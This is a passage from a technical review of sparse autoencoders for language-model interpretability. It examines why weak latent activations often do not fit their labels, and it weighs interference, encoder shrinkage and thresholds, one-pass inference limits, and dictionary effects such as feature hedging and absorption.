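Subtraction also requires the dictionary to contain the features that leak. If an SAE has latents for only 60 of the 100 features present, the interference from the other 40 remains. In the random example this would rarely matter, because interference from 40 features of equal strength has a standard deviation of about 0.1 and, at a cut-off of 0.5, would cause only about one false firing every 70 tokens. A missing feature that is very strong, or that lies close to one in the dictionary, could cause many more.

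Even when an ideal method could separate the features, the model's later layers may not do so. They also read activation vectors largely through dot products, so overlaps can affect the model's behaviour as well as the SAE's output. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) provide direct evidence in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*. They trained a one-layer transformer with 256 dimensions and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens, then calculated how much each token directly raised or lowered the score of every possible next token. The strongest direct effect of "IN" was to raise the score of "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text, so this connection can only make the predictions worse. It runs directly from tokens to outputs, so an SAE error could not have caused it.

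Turner, Wu and Batson measured how much each connection affected the predictions and whether it helped or harmed them. The connections with the largest effects were overwhelmingly helpful, and the most helpful had at least ten times the effect of any harmful one. The connection from "IN" to "utions" had about a thousandth of the effect of the token's most influential connections, because other parts of the model outweighed it. Interference therefore reaches the model's own computation, but its harmful effects in this network were comparatively small. These measurements cover connections between components, so they can't be used to tell how often interference makes a latent fire. A larger model may also suppress small leaks before they affect its output.

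### Predicting weak activations from other features

If interference causes a weak activation, the strengths and overlaps of the other features on the token should predict it. Regressing a latent's weak activations on the activity of other latents could test this. Weak activations should also be more common on tokens where many features are present or one is unusually strong.

Random and structured leaks would produce very different sets of weak examples. In the random example, each false firing comes from about 100 small contributions, and the combination changes from token to token. Of the 65,536 features, even the one that overlaps most with the latent would be only about four times as common among the false firings as elsewhere. An average feature in this example is present on 0.15% of tokens, so even at four times that rate it would appear in well under 1% of the false firings. Someone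 reading five of them would almost certainly find nothing in common.

Random leaks from other features can't account for all of a latent's weak activations. In intruder tests by Paulo and Belrose, raters could often pick out the snippet that didn't belong, even when the others were among the latent's weakest activations. Either some of those activations were real cases of a concept, or a few closely overlapping features caused many of them. For example, if a Christmas latent fires weakly whenever a "December" feature is strong, its weak examples will have December in common, and a rater will notice this without having seen the label.

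The interference explanation is therefore strongest when it relies on structured overlaps, but these are also the hardest to distinguish from graded membership. The Golden Gate Bridge latent may fire on other San Francisco landmarks because their directions overlap with the bridge's, or because the model represents them as weaker examples of the same concept. In Prieto and colleagues' network, the leak from "December" was useful because "December" makes "Christmas" more likely. A weak activation of "Christmas" could then be both a leak from another feature and a reasonable expression of low confidence.

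A successful prediction also wouldn't prove that interference is the cause. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) describes SAEs trained on artificial features, some of them correlated. The feature directions were all at right angles, so there was no overlap to cause a leak. But when training allowed too few latents to fire at once, single latents mixed several correlated features. Other features would predict such a latent's activations very well, even without interference. Adding overlap between the features made the results noisier but didn't change the pattern.

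Turner, Wu and Batson traced the inputs to one transcoder latent in their small model. The latent fires strongly on newlines in computer code and weakly on some other whitespace. Code earlier in the text, such as the word "public", raises the latent's pre-activation by similar amounts for the newlines and the other whitespace. The other whitespace tokens sharply lower the pre-activation, so they activate the latent only when the signal from the surrounding code is strong enough to overcome this. The context predicts these weak activations, but it does so through the same signal that the latent relies on to recognise newlines in code.

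## The view that the encoder is at fault

A leak becomes a weak activation if the encoder lets it through. Researchers have criticized the encoder's training penalty, its bias and its reliance on a single pass. The penalty causes shrinkage, which is the best known of these problems but the worst explanation for weak activations that don't match their labels.

### What shrinkage does to weak activations

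Take a vector that contains a single feature of strength $a$, and a latent whose decoder direction is exactly that feature's direction. If the latent's activation is $f$, the reconstruction misses by $a - f$, and the loss for a ReLU SAE with an L1 penalty becomes

$$(a-f)^2 + \lambda f .$$

The derivative with respect to $f$ is $-2(a-f) + \lambda$, which is zero when $f = a - \lambda/2$. Since an activation can't be negative, the best value is

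$$f = \max(0,\; a - \lambda/2).$$

With $\lambda = 1$, a strength of 5 becomes 4.5 and a strength of 0.4 becomes 0. Recording the 0.4 in full would remove 0.16 from the reconstruction error but add 0.4 to the penalty.

Shrinkage therefore sets the weakest activations to zero and lowers all the others by the same amount. It can't make a latent fire on unrelated text, because $f$ is never larger than $a$. It also keeps the surviving activations in the same order, so it can't move unrelated examples to the bottom of the range. If anything, it should make the weak activations that remain look more related to the label, because the ones it removes tend to be the least specific.

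Shrinkage affects which activations count as weak on an evenly spaced scale. If the strongest activation is 5, an activation of 0.6 is 12% of the way up the scale. If shrinkage lowers both by 0.5, they become 4.5 and 0.1, and the weaker one is only about 2% of the way up. Some activations that look negligible may therefore have been moderate before training shrank them.

Correcting the sizes improves ReLU SAEs, but not enough to match the Gated or TopK designs. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, froze the encoder and decoder directions of trained ReLU SAEs and learned a new scale and shift for the size of each latent's activations. This removed the shrinkage but closed only a small part of the gap in reconstruction quality with the Gated design, described below. Gao and colleagues froze the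 decoder and the choice of active latents, then optimized the value of each active latent. This raised the values on average in ReLU SAEs but not in TopK SAEs, and closed only part of the gap between the two designs.

Neither procedure changes which latents fire, so the remaining faults of ReLU SAEs must lie in the choice of active latents or in the dictionary. A bad choice of active latents could produce activations that don't fit their labels.

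### One number for the cut-off and the size

The bias provides a better argument against the encoder. In a ReLU encoder, a latent fires when $w_i \cdot x$ exceeds $-b_i$, so the bias sets the cut-off. But the encoder also subtracts this cut-off from every value that passes, so a cut-off high enough to stop false firings makes true activations too small.

In the random-leak example, raising the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.75 reduced false firings from about 45 per token to one every twenty tokens. A ReLU encoder with a bias of −0.75 would apply the higher cut-off, but it would record a feature of strength 1 as 0.25 and one of strength 5 as 4.25.

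A larger encoder gain can make up for the loss at only one strength. If training multiplies both the encoder direction and the bias by $g$, the cut-off stays at $\theta$ and a feature of strength $a$ gives

$$f = g\,(a - \theta), \qquad \text{which equals } a \text{ only when } a = \frac{g\,\theta}{g-1}.$$

With a cut-off of 0.75, the activations would be:

| True strength | Gain of 1 | Gain of 1.18 | Gain of 4 |
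|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.29 | 1 |
| 5 | 4.25 | 5 | 17 |
| 10 | 9.25 | 10.9 | 37 |

Even if a feature always has a strength of 1 when present, a gain of 4 would make its recorded values right only on average, because the gain also multiplies the leaks that reach the latent while the feature is present. In the random example, the standard deviation of those leaks would rise from 0.156 to 0.625, so the recorded value would often be far off on a particular token.

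Training on reconstruction therefore tends to leave false firings in place. With a gain of 1 and a cut-off of 0.5, an average false firing in the example adds about 0.003 to the squared error, when each latent's error is counted separately. Raising the cut-off to 0.75 would add 0.31 for every feature that is present. That would reduce the total error only if it stopped more than 90 false firings per present feature, and the example has fewer than one for every two present features. The L1 penalty does little to prevent false firings either, because it is proportional to total activation, and they contribute less than 4% of that.

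Rajamanoharan and colleagues use the same trade-off in *Jumping Ahead* to explain why SAEs need a separate threshold. The trade-off adds to the interference explanation by giving a reason why a trained ReLU encoder would let through many small leaks that it could have blocked.

### Separating the cut-off from the size

A Gated SAE uses two biases instead of one. It first computes the dot product $w_i \cdot x$, as a ReLU SAE does, and derives two numbers from it:

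$$q_i = w_i \cdot x + b_i^{\text{gate}}, \qquad m_i = \rho_i\,(w_i \cdot x) + b_i^{\text{mag}} .$$

The latent fires only if the gate value $q_i$ is positive, and its activation is then $m_i$ (or zero if $m_i$ is negative). The scale $\rho_i$ is a positive number that the SAE learns for each latent. If the gate bias is −0.75, the scale is 1 and the magnitude bias is 0, then dot products of 0.7, 0.8 and 5 give activations of 0, 0.8 and 5.

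A gate that is either open or closed provides no gradient for training, so Rajamanoharan and Conmy's group apply the L1 penalty to the positive part of $q_i$. To keep the gate values informative, they also require these positive parts to give a good reconstruction when passed through a frozen copy of the decoder. The penalty can then shrink the gate values, which only determine whether a latent fires, without directly shrinking the magnitudes. Performance fell when they let this second reconstruction task update the decoder as well.

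Both numbers come from the same dot product, so the gate is equivalent to a threshold on $m_i$ at $b_i^{\text{mag}} - \rho_i b_i^{\text{gate}}$. A Gated SAE of this kind is therefore a JumpReLU SAE trained with a different method.

Gated SAEs showed almost no shrinkage and needed about half as many active latents for a comparable reconstruction. Their interpretability improved less clearly. Raters who didn't know which design a latent came from judged 342 latents from Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-7B, scoring 0 for uninterpretable, 1 for maybe and 2 for interpretable. Gated latents scored 0.13 higher on average, which narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.06). But the raters looked for an explanation that fitted especially the strongest examples, so a design that improved only the weak activations might not have scored higher.

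JumpReLU SAEs learn the threshold directly. In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan and colleagues also replace the L1 penalty with an L0 penalty, which adds $\lambda$ to the loss for each active latent, however strongly it fires. For a single feature of strength $a$, firing at the correct strength adds $\lambda$ to the loss, and staying at zero adds $a^2$. The loss is therefore lowest when the code keeps $a$ unchanged if $a^2 > \lambda$ and sets it to zero otherwise. With $\lambda = 1$, a strength of 5 stays at 5, while 0.4 and 0.8 both become 0.

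A count of active latents has no useful gradient either, so the training method estimates one from pre-activations in a narrow window around the threshold. The threshold rises when activations near it reduce the reconstruction error by less than $\lambda$ on average, and falls when they reduce it by more. Its final value therefore depends only on reconstruction. If the activations just above the threshold mix real cases that greatly reduce the error with leaks that slightly increase it, the average reduction can still equal $\lambda$, and the leaks remain.

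*Jumping Ahead* compares the interpretability of JumpReLU, Gated and TopK SAEs trained on Gemma 2 9B. Five raters each judged whether one latent from each of 81 SAEs had mostly one meaning, using examples from the whole activation range. The three designs received similar ratings. In an automated test, Google's Gemini Flash wrote an explanation of each latent and then used it to predict the latent's activations on the same texts. The correlation between predicted and real activations varied slightly between designs and far more between individual latents.

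These results provide little evidence about the encoder's role in weak activations. All three designs already separate the cut-off from the size of the activation, and the comparison includes no ReLU SAEs. Each latent gets a single rating, and the correlations depend mostly on the largest activations. The scores could have looked the same whether thresholds had removed most of the unrelated weak activations from all three designs or from none of them.

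*Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Wieciech, Awrahman and colleagues, 2026) extends the separation to negative values by giving each latent two thresholds, so that it can fire positively or negatively along one decoder direction. With half as many latents, these SAEs reconstructed activations about as well as Gated SAEs. But in a blinded audit, a latent's positive and negative activations rarely had meanings that could be named as opposites. An activation can therefore pass a learned threshold and improve the reconstruction without fitting the obvious label.

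### What TopK does to small activations

In a TopK SAE the cut-off changes from token to token, because it is the largest value outside the top $k$. Gao and colleagues found that removing the encoder bias made no clear difference to the final error. This fits the argument that the bias has two functions, since TopK already performs one of them by setting the cut-off.

A cut-off that adapts to each token can also cause false firings. Suppose $k$ is 32 and a token has only 20 features that the dictionary has latents for. The SAE will fill the other 12 places with the largest leaks, however small they are. On a token with 50 such features, it will drop at least 18 of them, and some of those may have much larger values than the leaks it kept on the first token. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that using exactly $k$ latents on every token is probably not ideal.

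They nevertheless credit TopK with making random activating examples more consistent in meaning by "effectively clamping small activations to zero". Their evidence comes from a program that describes latents of GPT-2 small by short token patterns. The program takes up to 16 random firings of a latent. For each one, it finds the shortest run of tokens that still activates the latent and checks which of those tokens can be swapped for a wildcard. It then tests the patterns on other text. The share of new firings that the patterns matched was more than 1.5 times as high for TopK latents as for ReLU latents. The share of matching text on which the latent fired was slightly lower for TopK, at just over 0.9 times the ReLU figure.

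This is good evidence that firings of TopK latents follow simple token patterns more often than firings of ReLU latents do. It is weaker evidence for the proposed cause, because the program can't recognise patterns of meaning and so counts a weak firing on a related idea as spurious. The results are also not separated by activation strength. And the two kinds of SAE had the same number of latents, with similar numbers active per token, so the average latent fired about equally often in both. If TopK latents were simply ReLU latents without their small activations, they would fire less often.

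Even a direct test of clamping would be hard to interpret. When specificity rises with activation strength, deleting the weakest activations raises average specificity, whatever caused them. Ignoring all activations of the Arabic latent up to 5 would raise its specificity from 81% to 98%, but the latent would also miss every Arabic token on which it had fired at 5 or below. Gao and colleagues describe two GPT-2 latents that track how far into the text a token is, one firing more towards the end and the other towards the beginning. They think TopK probably stops both from firing at lower values that would have been accurate.

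### Why one pass is not enough

Gated, JumpReLU and TopK encoders work in a single pass, as ReLU encoders do, so a leak larger than the cut-off still gets through. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) proves that such an encoder can't always find the correct code, even when it is recoverable.

The theorem concerns $N$ features stored in $M < N$ dimensions, with up to $K \geq 2$ features present at once. It assumes that $M$ is at least about $K \log(N/K)$ and that the feature directions satisfy the restricted isometry property, which roughly means that combinations of a few features keep nearly their original length. Under these conditions, an iterative method can find the features and their strengths. This guarantee comes from compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements.

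The proof considers what a perfect ReLU encoder without biases would have to do:

1. When only feature $i$ is present, with strength $a_i$, latent $i$ must have a pre-activation of $a_i$.
2. When feature $j$ is present as well, with strength $a_j$, the pre-activation of latent $i$ changes by $a_j\,(w_i \cdot d_j)$. The correct answer for latent $i$ is still $a_i$, so $w_i \cdot d_j$ must be zero.
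3. The same holds for every pair of features, so the table of all overlaps $w_i \cdot d_j$ must have ones on the diagonal and zeros everywhere else. Such a table has rank $N$.
4. But all the vectors have only $M$ coordinates, so the table's rank can't be more than $M$, which is less than $N$.

The second step is necessary because negative overlaps lower the true activation of latent $i$ when both features are present, although they do no harm while feature $i$ is absent. This step should also apply to JumpReLU and TopK encoders, which leave surviving values unchanged.

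The theorem is compatible with an SAE encoder that never fires falsely, because it requires every sparse combination to be decoded exactly and its contradiction comes from the size of true activations. Suppose that every feature has a strength of 1, at most three are present at once, and no two feature directions overlap by more than 0.1. A latent that reads along its own feature's direction then gets at least 0.8 when the feature is present and at most 0.3 when it is absent. A threshold of 0.5 correctly identifies which features are present, although the recorded strengths can be off by up to 0.2. O'Neill and colleagues themselves cite earlier results in which a one-pass encoder close to the true dictionary finds the right features with high probability on random data.

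False firings become unavoidable sooner when feature strengths vary. If one feature in this example had a strength of 10, it could leak 1 into a latent whose feature is absent, and no threshold could separate that leak from a real case of strength 1. An iterative method could still tell the two apart by accounting for the strong feature first.

### Better inference with the same dictionary

O'Neill and colleagues measured the gap on artificial data, mostly with 16 features in 8 dimensions and three features present at a time. In one experiment they trained encoders directly on the true strengths, so a poor dictionary could not have affected the result. An encoder with an extra hidden layer of 1,024 units had a correlation with the true strengths about 0.1 higher than the one-layer encoder's. The gap was slightly larger with 1,000 features in 200 dimensions.

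In another experiment, all methods received the true dictionary but not the correct strengths. The encoder with a hidden layer scored nearly 10% higher than the standard one, and a procedure that optimised the code separately for each input scored highest. This supports the claim that much of the error can come from the encoder when the dictionary is perfect. But the score is a correlation, which combines false firings with errors in strength, and about half of the true strengths were negative, unlike the activations of an ordinary SAE. The scores therefore can't be used to estimate how many weak activations a better encoder would remove from a language model's dictionary.

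The best evidence from real models comes from the Gated SAE study. The researchers kept only the decoders of trained SAEs, as fixed dictionaries, and found new codes with gradient pursuit. This method starts with no active latents, repeatedly adds the one that best fits the part of the vector still unexplained, and adjusts the values of those already chosen. It is much more powerful than an SAE encoder, though it doesn't guarantee the best possible code, which would be impractical to compute for dictionaries of this size.

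Replacing the encoder helped ReLU SAEs more than Gated SAEs, and correcting shrinkage accounted for only part of the difference. The best ReLU dictionary came from an SAE with about 99 active latents per token, and the best Gated dictionary from one with about 20. The two performed about equally well once gradient pursuit selected the latents, so the ReLU dictionary was nearly as good as the Gated one even though its own encoder activated five times as many latents. Rajamanoharan and colleagues note that ReLU SAEs tend to have many latents with very low activations, and suggest that deleting these might close some of the gap between the designs.

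If many weak activations can be removed with little harm to the reconstruction, the encoder probably produced them unnecessarily. But this study measured how well the language model performed with the reconstructed vectors. It didn't check whether the activations that gradient pursuit removed or kept matched their labels. The removed activations could include real but minor cases of a concept that contribute too little to the vector to be kept in a sparse code.

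O'Neill and colleagues did compare labels, but with a separate dictionary for each method. They trained a standard SAE, an SAE with an extra hidden layer in its encoder, and an iterative sparse-coding method on one layer of GPT-2 small. GPT-4o labeled 500 latents from each, and a second copy used each label to predict which new examples would activate that latent. The median F1 score, which combines the accuracy and completeness of the predictions, was 0.83 for the SAE with the hidden layer and about 0.6 for each of the other two methods.

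The score of 0.83 suggests that a better encoder can help, but accurate inference does not seem to be enough. Sparse coding recovered features best in the artificial experiments, yet it did not beat the standard SAE here. O'Neill and colleagues attribute its low score to poor training, which is plausible because it also had the largest reconstruction error of the three. The labels came from each latent's ten strongest tokens, and the researchers recommend that future tests sample the rest of the range.

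There is also a long-standing worry that powerful inference methods might find features that the language model itself can't extract. Bricken and colleagues argued this about iterative methods, because the model's own layers work more like an SAE encoder. O'Neill and colleagues consider this argument too restrictive, because activation vectors are the product of many layers of computation.

### Weak firings in TopK and JumpReLU dictionaries

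TopK SAEs separate the cut-off for activating from the activation's size, yet many of their weak activations still look unrelated to their labels. This suggests that the bias of ReLU encoders isn't the main cause. In Paulo and Belrose's intruder tests, which used TopK SAEs, raters did worse on the weakest decile of activations than on the strongest. Gao and colleagues likewise report that a large fraction of random activations in their TopK SAEs, especially for GPT-4, don't yet fit a single meaning well.

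The newer TopK and JumpReLU SAEs have more latents that fire on over 10% of tokens than Gated SAEs do, and these latents tend to be less interpretable. In *Jumping Ahead*, they made up less than 0.06% of about 131,000 latents. But 78 latents, about 0.06% of the total, would supply about eight of the activations on an average token if each fired on 10% of tokens. They would therefore make up a much larger share of a random sample of activations than of a random sample of latents.

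These observations suggest that the bias isn't the whole explanation, but the encoder could still be the cause. TopK and JumpReLU encoders still compute activations in one pass, and TopK can fill its spare slots with leaks.

Gao and colleagues describe an unusually clear example of the problem, a TopK latent that recurs in their dictionaries for GPT-2 small and represents the first position in the text. Its activation on the first token is usually between 14.6 and 14.8. It also fires much more weakly on later tokens, in ways that look uninterpretable, and Gao and colleagues suspect interference. Their texts were 64 tokens long, so only 1.6% of tokens come first, but the latent is active on about 30% of all tokens. Roughly 95% of its activations must therefore be on later tokens. Since a token either comes first or doesn't, these can't be milder cases of the labelled concept.

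The same dictionaries contain a second latent whose decoder direction is nearly opposite to the first-position latent's. Gao and colleagues find such opposites for several latents that fire very often, and the rarer latent of each pair always seems uninterpretable. They suspect that training failed to find a better solution and that the rarer latent cancels false activations of the more frequent one. When the two cancel on a token, setting both to zero would give the same reconstruction with two fewer active latents. A better inference procedure could remove these activations without changing the dictionary, although a dictionary that needs a latent to cancel another's errors divides the model's features poorly.

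## The view that the dictionary divides concepts badly

If the latents pointed in the wrong directions, even an encoder that found the best code for every vector would produce weak activations that don't fit the latents' labels. Bricken and colleagues suggested that a latent at a slight angle to the desired feature could go wrong at low activations but not at the top of the range, and simple geometry explains why.

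Suppose a model represents recipes along one direction and fractions along a perpendicular one, and the two often occur together, as in "½ cup". A latent labelled "recipes" has encoder and decoder directions tilted 15° from the recipe direction towards the fraction direction. If the latent has no bias, it responds to the recipe feature at 0.97 (cos 15°) of the feature's strength, and to the fraction feature at 0.26 (sin 15°).

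| Features present, each at a strength of 1 | Activation |
|---|---|
| Recipe and fraction | 1.22 |
| Recipe only | 0.97 |
| Fraction only | 0.26 |

A fraction in an algebra textbook will therefore activate the latent weakly, and someone who knows only the label will see no connection. If both features have the same maximum strength, a fraction alone can reach only 21% of the latent's maximum. On a scale of eleven equal intervals, these activations would fall in the bottom three, and the top intervals would contain only recipes. Some weak activations would still match the label, because a weak recipe feature can activate the latent less than a strong fraction feature does.

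This response is part of the same sum as interference in the pre-activation equation, but it has a different cause. The model has kept the two features perpendicular, but the SAE has learned an encoder direction that overlaps with both. The overlap of 0.26 is also large, about 17 times the typical overlap between random directions in 4,096 dimensions.

Better inference with the same dictionary wouldn't solve the problem. If no latent represents fractions, the best reconstruction of a lone fraction still activates the recipe latent at 0.26, which removes about 7% of the squared error. Only a strong enough sparsity penalty would set that activation to zero.

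### Why training mixes correlated features

Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, show that training produces such tilts when a dictionary has too few latents and the features are correlated. They call this hedging. Their simplest experiment has two perpendicular features and an SAE with a single latent. The first feature is present on 25% of inputs, and the second is present on a fifth of those inputs and on no others. Ideally, the latent would represent only the first feature, but it also learned a component of the second about a quarter as large, which tilted it by 14°.

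This angle can be calculated. With one latent and a constant offset, an SAE can reconstruct only points on a line, and the squared error is lowest when the line follows the direction in which the data vary most. For perpendicular features with variances $v_1 > v_2$ and covariance $v_{12}$, that direction lies at an angle $\phi$ from the first feature, where

$$\tan 2\phi = \frac{2\,v_{12}}{v_1 - v_2}.$$

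In this experiment $v_1 = 0.1875$, $v_2 = 0.0475$ and $v_{12} = 0.0375$, so $\phi$ is 14.1°, which is consistent with what the SAE learned. The tilt makes the squared error about 20% lower than that of a latent pointing exactly along the first feature.

The formula also fits the other experiments. When the features were independent, their covariance was zero and the latent did not tilt. When the second feature was less common if the first was present, the covariance was negative and the latent tilted away from the second feature.

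Some of these tilts don't cause unrelated activations. In the first experiment, the first feature is like "dog" and the second is like "poodle". A poodle is always a dog, so the poodle feature can raise the dog latent's activation but can't activate it on a text without dogs. A tilt can cause unrelated activations only if the second feature also occurs without the first, as fractions do.

Chanin and colleagues tested this case too, with a second feature that appeared in 20% of the inputs containing the first and 10% of the others. Without a sparsity penalty, the formula gives a tilt of about 13°. The latent would then fire at 0.22 whenever the second feature occurred alone, which would account for 23% of its firings. Its specificity would be zero in the bottom two deciles of activation and perfect in the top seven.

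In this experiment, a high L1 penalty prevented the tilt because tilting towards a companion that occurs alone makes the latent fire more often. The penalty did not prevent the tilt when one feature implied the other or when the features tended to exclude each other, because those tilts cause no extra firings. The L1 penalty therefore discourages the kind of mixing that produces unrelated activations, although the mixing remained when the penalty was low.

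When a latent tilts away from a second feature, it activates more weakly on correct inputs that also contain that feature. With a tilt of −15°, its activation falls from 0.97 to 0.71 when both features are present at a strength of 1. *Sparse but Wrong* gives the example of a latent for French poetry that contains a negative component of "Harry Potter". It would activate less strongly on a French poem about Harry Potter than on other French poems, even though the label fits equally well.

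Bricken and colleagues calculated that a single on-off neuron, given four mutually exclusive features, makes better next-token predictions if it responds to two of them than if it responds to one. They hoped SAEs would largely avoid this mixing because SAEs train on squared error instead of prediction loss. The hedging experiments show that squared error can also reward mixing if the features are correlated and latents are scarce.

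To look for hedging in language models, Chanin and colleagues trained SAEs with between 128 and 65,536 latents. They added 64 latents to each SAE and trained it further, alongside a copy without the additions. If an old latent's decoder direction contained part of a feature that now has its own latent, it should lose that part, so the change should lie along the new latent's direction. The old latents changed in this way more than would be expected with random directions. The effect was far larger in SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer, but it was still above zero in the largest.

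This is good evidence that real dictionaries mix features, but it doesn't show how many weak activations the mixing causes. The measure combines both kinds of mixing, and having some "poodle" in a dog latent can't make it fire on unrelated text.

Raters in Paulo and Belrose's tests often found the intruder among a latent's weakest snippets. A single companion concept, such as fractions, could explain this, as could a leak from one close neighbour. A latent that mixed in dozens of companions would produce a less obvious pattern.

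### Too few active latents

A dictionary with a latent for every feature can still mix features if training allows too few latents to fire at once. *Sparse but Wrong* demonstrates this with five perpendicular features, each present on 40% of inputs, so that two are present on average. The first feature tends to occur with each of the other four, which are otherwise uncorrelated. An SAE with an average of two active latents learned all five correctly. At an average of 1.8, the latents for the other four features each took on a component of the first, even though training had started from the correct dictionary.

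A larger experiment used 50 features, with 11 present on average. When the SAE could use only five latents at a time, its squared error was 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the correct dictionary under the same limit. The limit distorted every latent, whereas an SAE with 18 active latents still learned many features correctly. Researchers usually compare SAEs by their reconstruction error at equal sparsity, so they may prefer a dictionary with worse directions.

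Nobody knows how many features are present on a typical token in a language model, so *Sparse but Wrong* uses an indirect measure. It projects activation vectors onto all the decoder directions. A latent that represents one rare feature should have a projection near zero on most tokens, while a latent that mixes several features should have a nonzero projection whenever any of them is present. In layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, the projections were widely spread when an average of 10 latents were active and much closer to zero when 200 were. The SAEs received activations from the same model, so overlap between the model's own features can't explain the difference.

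The best number of active latents for this layer seemed to be 200 to 250, and classifiers that used only a few latents also performed best near that range. Across models and layers, most open-source SAEs have fewer than 100 active latents. The best number is less certain for layer 5, where the measure barely changed over a wide range.

A low limit on the number of active latents mixes their directions, which gives a latent more small pre-activations on unrelated text. But it also tends to raise the cut-off, which removes more small pre-activations. In the experiments with BatchTopK, a version of TopK that chooses the largest activations across many tokens at once, the cut-off was highest when the fewest latents were active. An SAE could therefore have badly mixed directions and still show few weak activations.

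### Siblings from a split concept

Larger dictionaries split concepts more finely. As Bricken and colleagues increased their dictionary from 512 latents to 4,096 and then 16,384, the number of latents for base64 text rose from one to three to many more. Of the three, one activated mainly on letters, another mainly on digits, and the third on base64 that encoded ordinary text. Bricken and colleagues suspect that the model stores such features in tight clusters, which larger dictionaries resolve in more detail.

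Suppose two sibling features have directions 30° apart. An encoder aligned with the first responds to the second at cos 30°, or 0.87 of its strength. Tilting the encoder away from the second by 40° reduces this to 0.34, but also reduces the response to the first to 0.77. A 60° tilt would eliminate the response to the second but halve the response to the first. If training produces a smaller tilt, and the bias doesn't remove the remaining response, each latent will fire weakly on its sibling's cases.

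These activations usually look related to the label. If a latent for digits in base64 fires weakly on letters in base64, a strict scorer may count an error, but a reader will see the connection. It is harder to see when the siblings share a word and the label describes only the context. Bricken and colleagues found more than a hundred latents in one dictionary that responded mainly to "the" in different contexts. If one of these is labelled "mathematical prose" and fires weakly on "the" in a recipe, the label will seem irrelevant because it doesn't mention "the".

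In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) found a similar case with images. One latent in a dictionary for CLIP covers swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiard tables. They attribute this to CLIP's training on captions, in which all of these can be a "pool". If the latent were labelled "swimming pools", the billiard tables would look like errors, although the latent seems to follow a grouping that the model learned.

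Dividing a concept further can't always give each part a latent that fires on it alone. In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) treat a concept as a set of examples and ask when one ReLU latent can fire on all of them and on nothing else. The latent's cut-off forms a flat boundary, so every example must lie on one side and everything else on the other. This is possible only if the smallest convex regions around the two groups share no point.

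If a model stored years in order along a line, for example, no single latent could fire on all of the 1990s without also firing on an earlier or later decade. Two latents together could identify the 1990s, one firing on years from 1990 onwards and the other on years up to 1999, but a label for the decade would fit neither alone. Zhang and colleagues warn that this problem is especially likely with narrower concepts inside broader ones. Their theorems concern what an encoder could represent, and a trained encoder may do worse.

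### Cases that a specific latent takes over

Splitting can leave gaps in a latent's coverage. The Arabic-script latent that Bricken and colleagues studied did not fire on five examples of the prefix "al-", where another Arabic latent fired instead. Feature absorption leaves similar gaps in a general latent wherever a more specific one has absorbed its direction.

In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied absorption by asking Gemma 2 2B for the first letter of a word. For each letter, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the activation vector, and picked the latent whose encoder direction was closest to the probe's. One such latent, in layer 3, identified words starting with S fairly well, with an F1 score of 0.81, but it did not fire on "short", which the probe could classify and the model could spell.

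A second latent, for variants of the word "short", fired instead. Its decoder direction had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe for S, about a fifth of the first latent's. But it fired about five times as strongly, so it added a similar amount of the S direction to the reconstruction. When the researchers set this latent to zero, the model's preference for the correct letter fell far more than when they set any other latent to zero. After they removed the probe's direction from the latent, setting it to zero had no significant effect. The model was therefore relying on the part of the "short" latent that represented the letter S.

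Absorption lowers the L1 penalty by reducing the total activation needed to reconstruct features that occur together. Suppose that "short" and "starts with S" are perpendicular features, each with a strength of 1. Two separate latents need a total activation of 2 to reconstruct them, while a single latent whose decoder points halfway between them needs only 1.41. In an experiment with four perpendicular features, Chanin and colleagues found absorption when one feature occurred only in the presence of another, but not when all four were independent. They also found it in every language-model SAE they tested.

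Absorption lowers a latent's sensitivity by stopping it from firing on some inputs that fit its label. It doesn't directly lower specificity, because it doesn't add false activations. In the four-feature experiment, the specific latent's decoder contained both the general and the specific feature, but its encoder responded only to the specific one, so the latent didn't fire on the general feature alone. If an encoder separated the two features less well, the "short" latent might fire weakly on "sugar" because both words start with S. The activation would look unrelated to anyone thinking about meaning instead of spelling.

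Changing the size of the dictionary tends to reduce either hedging or absorption while making the other worse. When one feature implies another and the dictionary has room for only one latent, training mixes the two features in that latent, which is hedging. With room for both, the sparsity penalty encourages absorption instead.

The number of active latents also matters in the first-letter task, where Chanin and colleagues found that SAEs with few active latents tended to have first-letter latents with high specificity and low sensitivity, while SAEs with many had the reverse. Mixing alone would predict lower specificity when few latents are active, so the higher cut-off probably has the larger effect here. The best balance for layers 0 to 12 came at about 25 to 50 active latents, far fewer than the 200 to 250 that *Sparse but Wrong* recommends for layer 12. The two results come from different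 tasks and SAEs, and Chanin and colleagues caution against inferring an ideal number from theirs, because the best number varies between letters.

Gaps in where a latent fires are easier to notice in images than in text. In *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026) mapped where latents fire and found holes inside the objects the latents should cover. They also found that different latents often account for neighbouring patches of the same region. They argue that this happens partly because an SAE treats every patch separately. Shuffling the patches of an image leaves the training loss unchanged, so nothing in the loss favours one latent that covers a whole lawn over several that each cover scattered pieces of it.

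### When absorption is only partial

The general latent can fire weakly instead of turning off. For example, a simple encoder for "starts with S" could subtract the strength of "short" from the strength of "starts with S". If both strengths were 1, the latent would output 0. If only "short" dropped to 0.7, the latent would fire at 0.3, even though the word still starts with S.

Grandien and colleagues looked for this partial form, which they call soft absorption, in six types of SAE trained on image models. They paired general latents with specific ones by how often the two fired together, then compared their activation strengths on 500,000 images. They argue that when a specific latent fires more strongly, the general latent usually should too. In standard TopK SAEs, the two strengths had little consistent relationship, and the general latent was often the weaker one. Matryoshka SAEs, in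 which nested parts of the dictionary must each reconstruct the input, left fewer general latents completely silent but were still prone to soft absorption.

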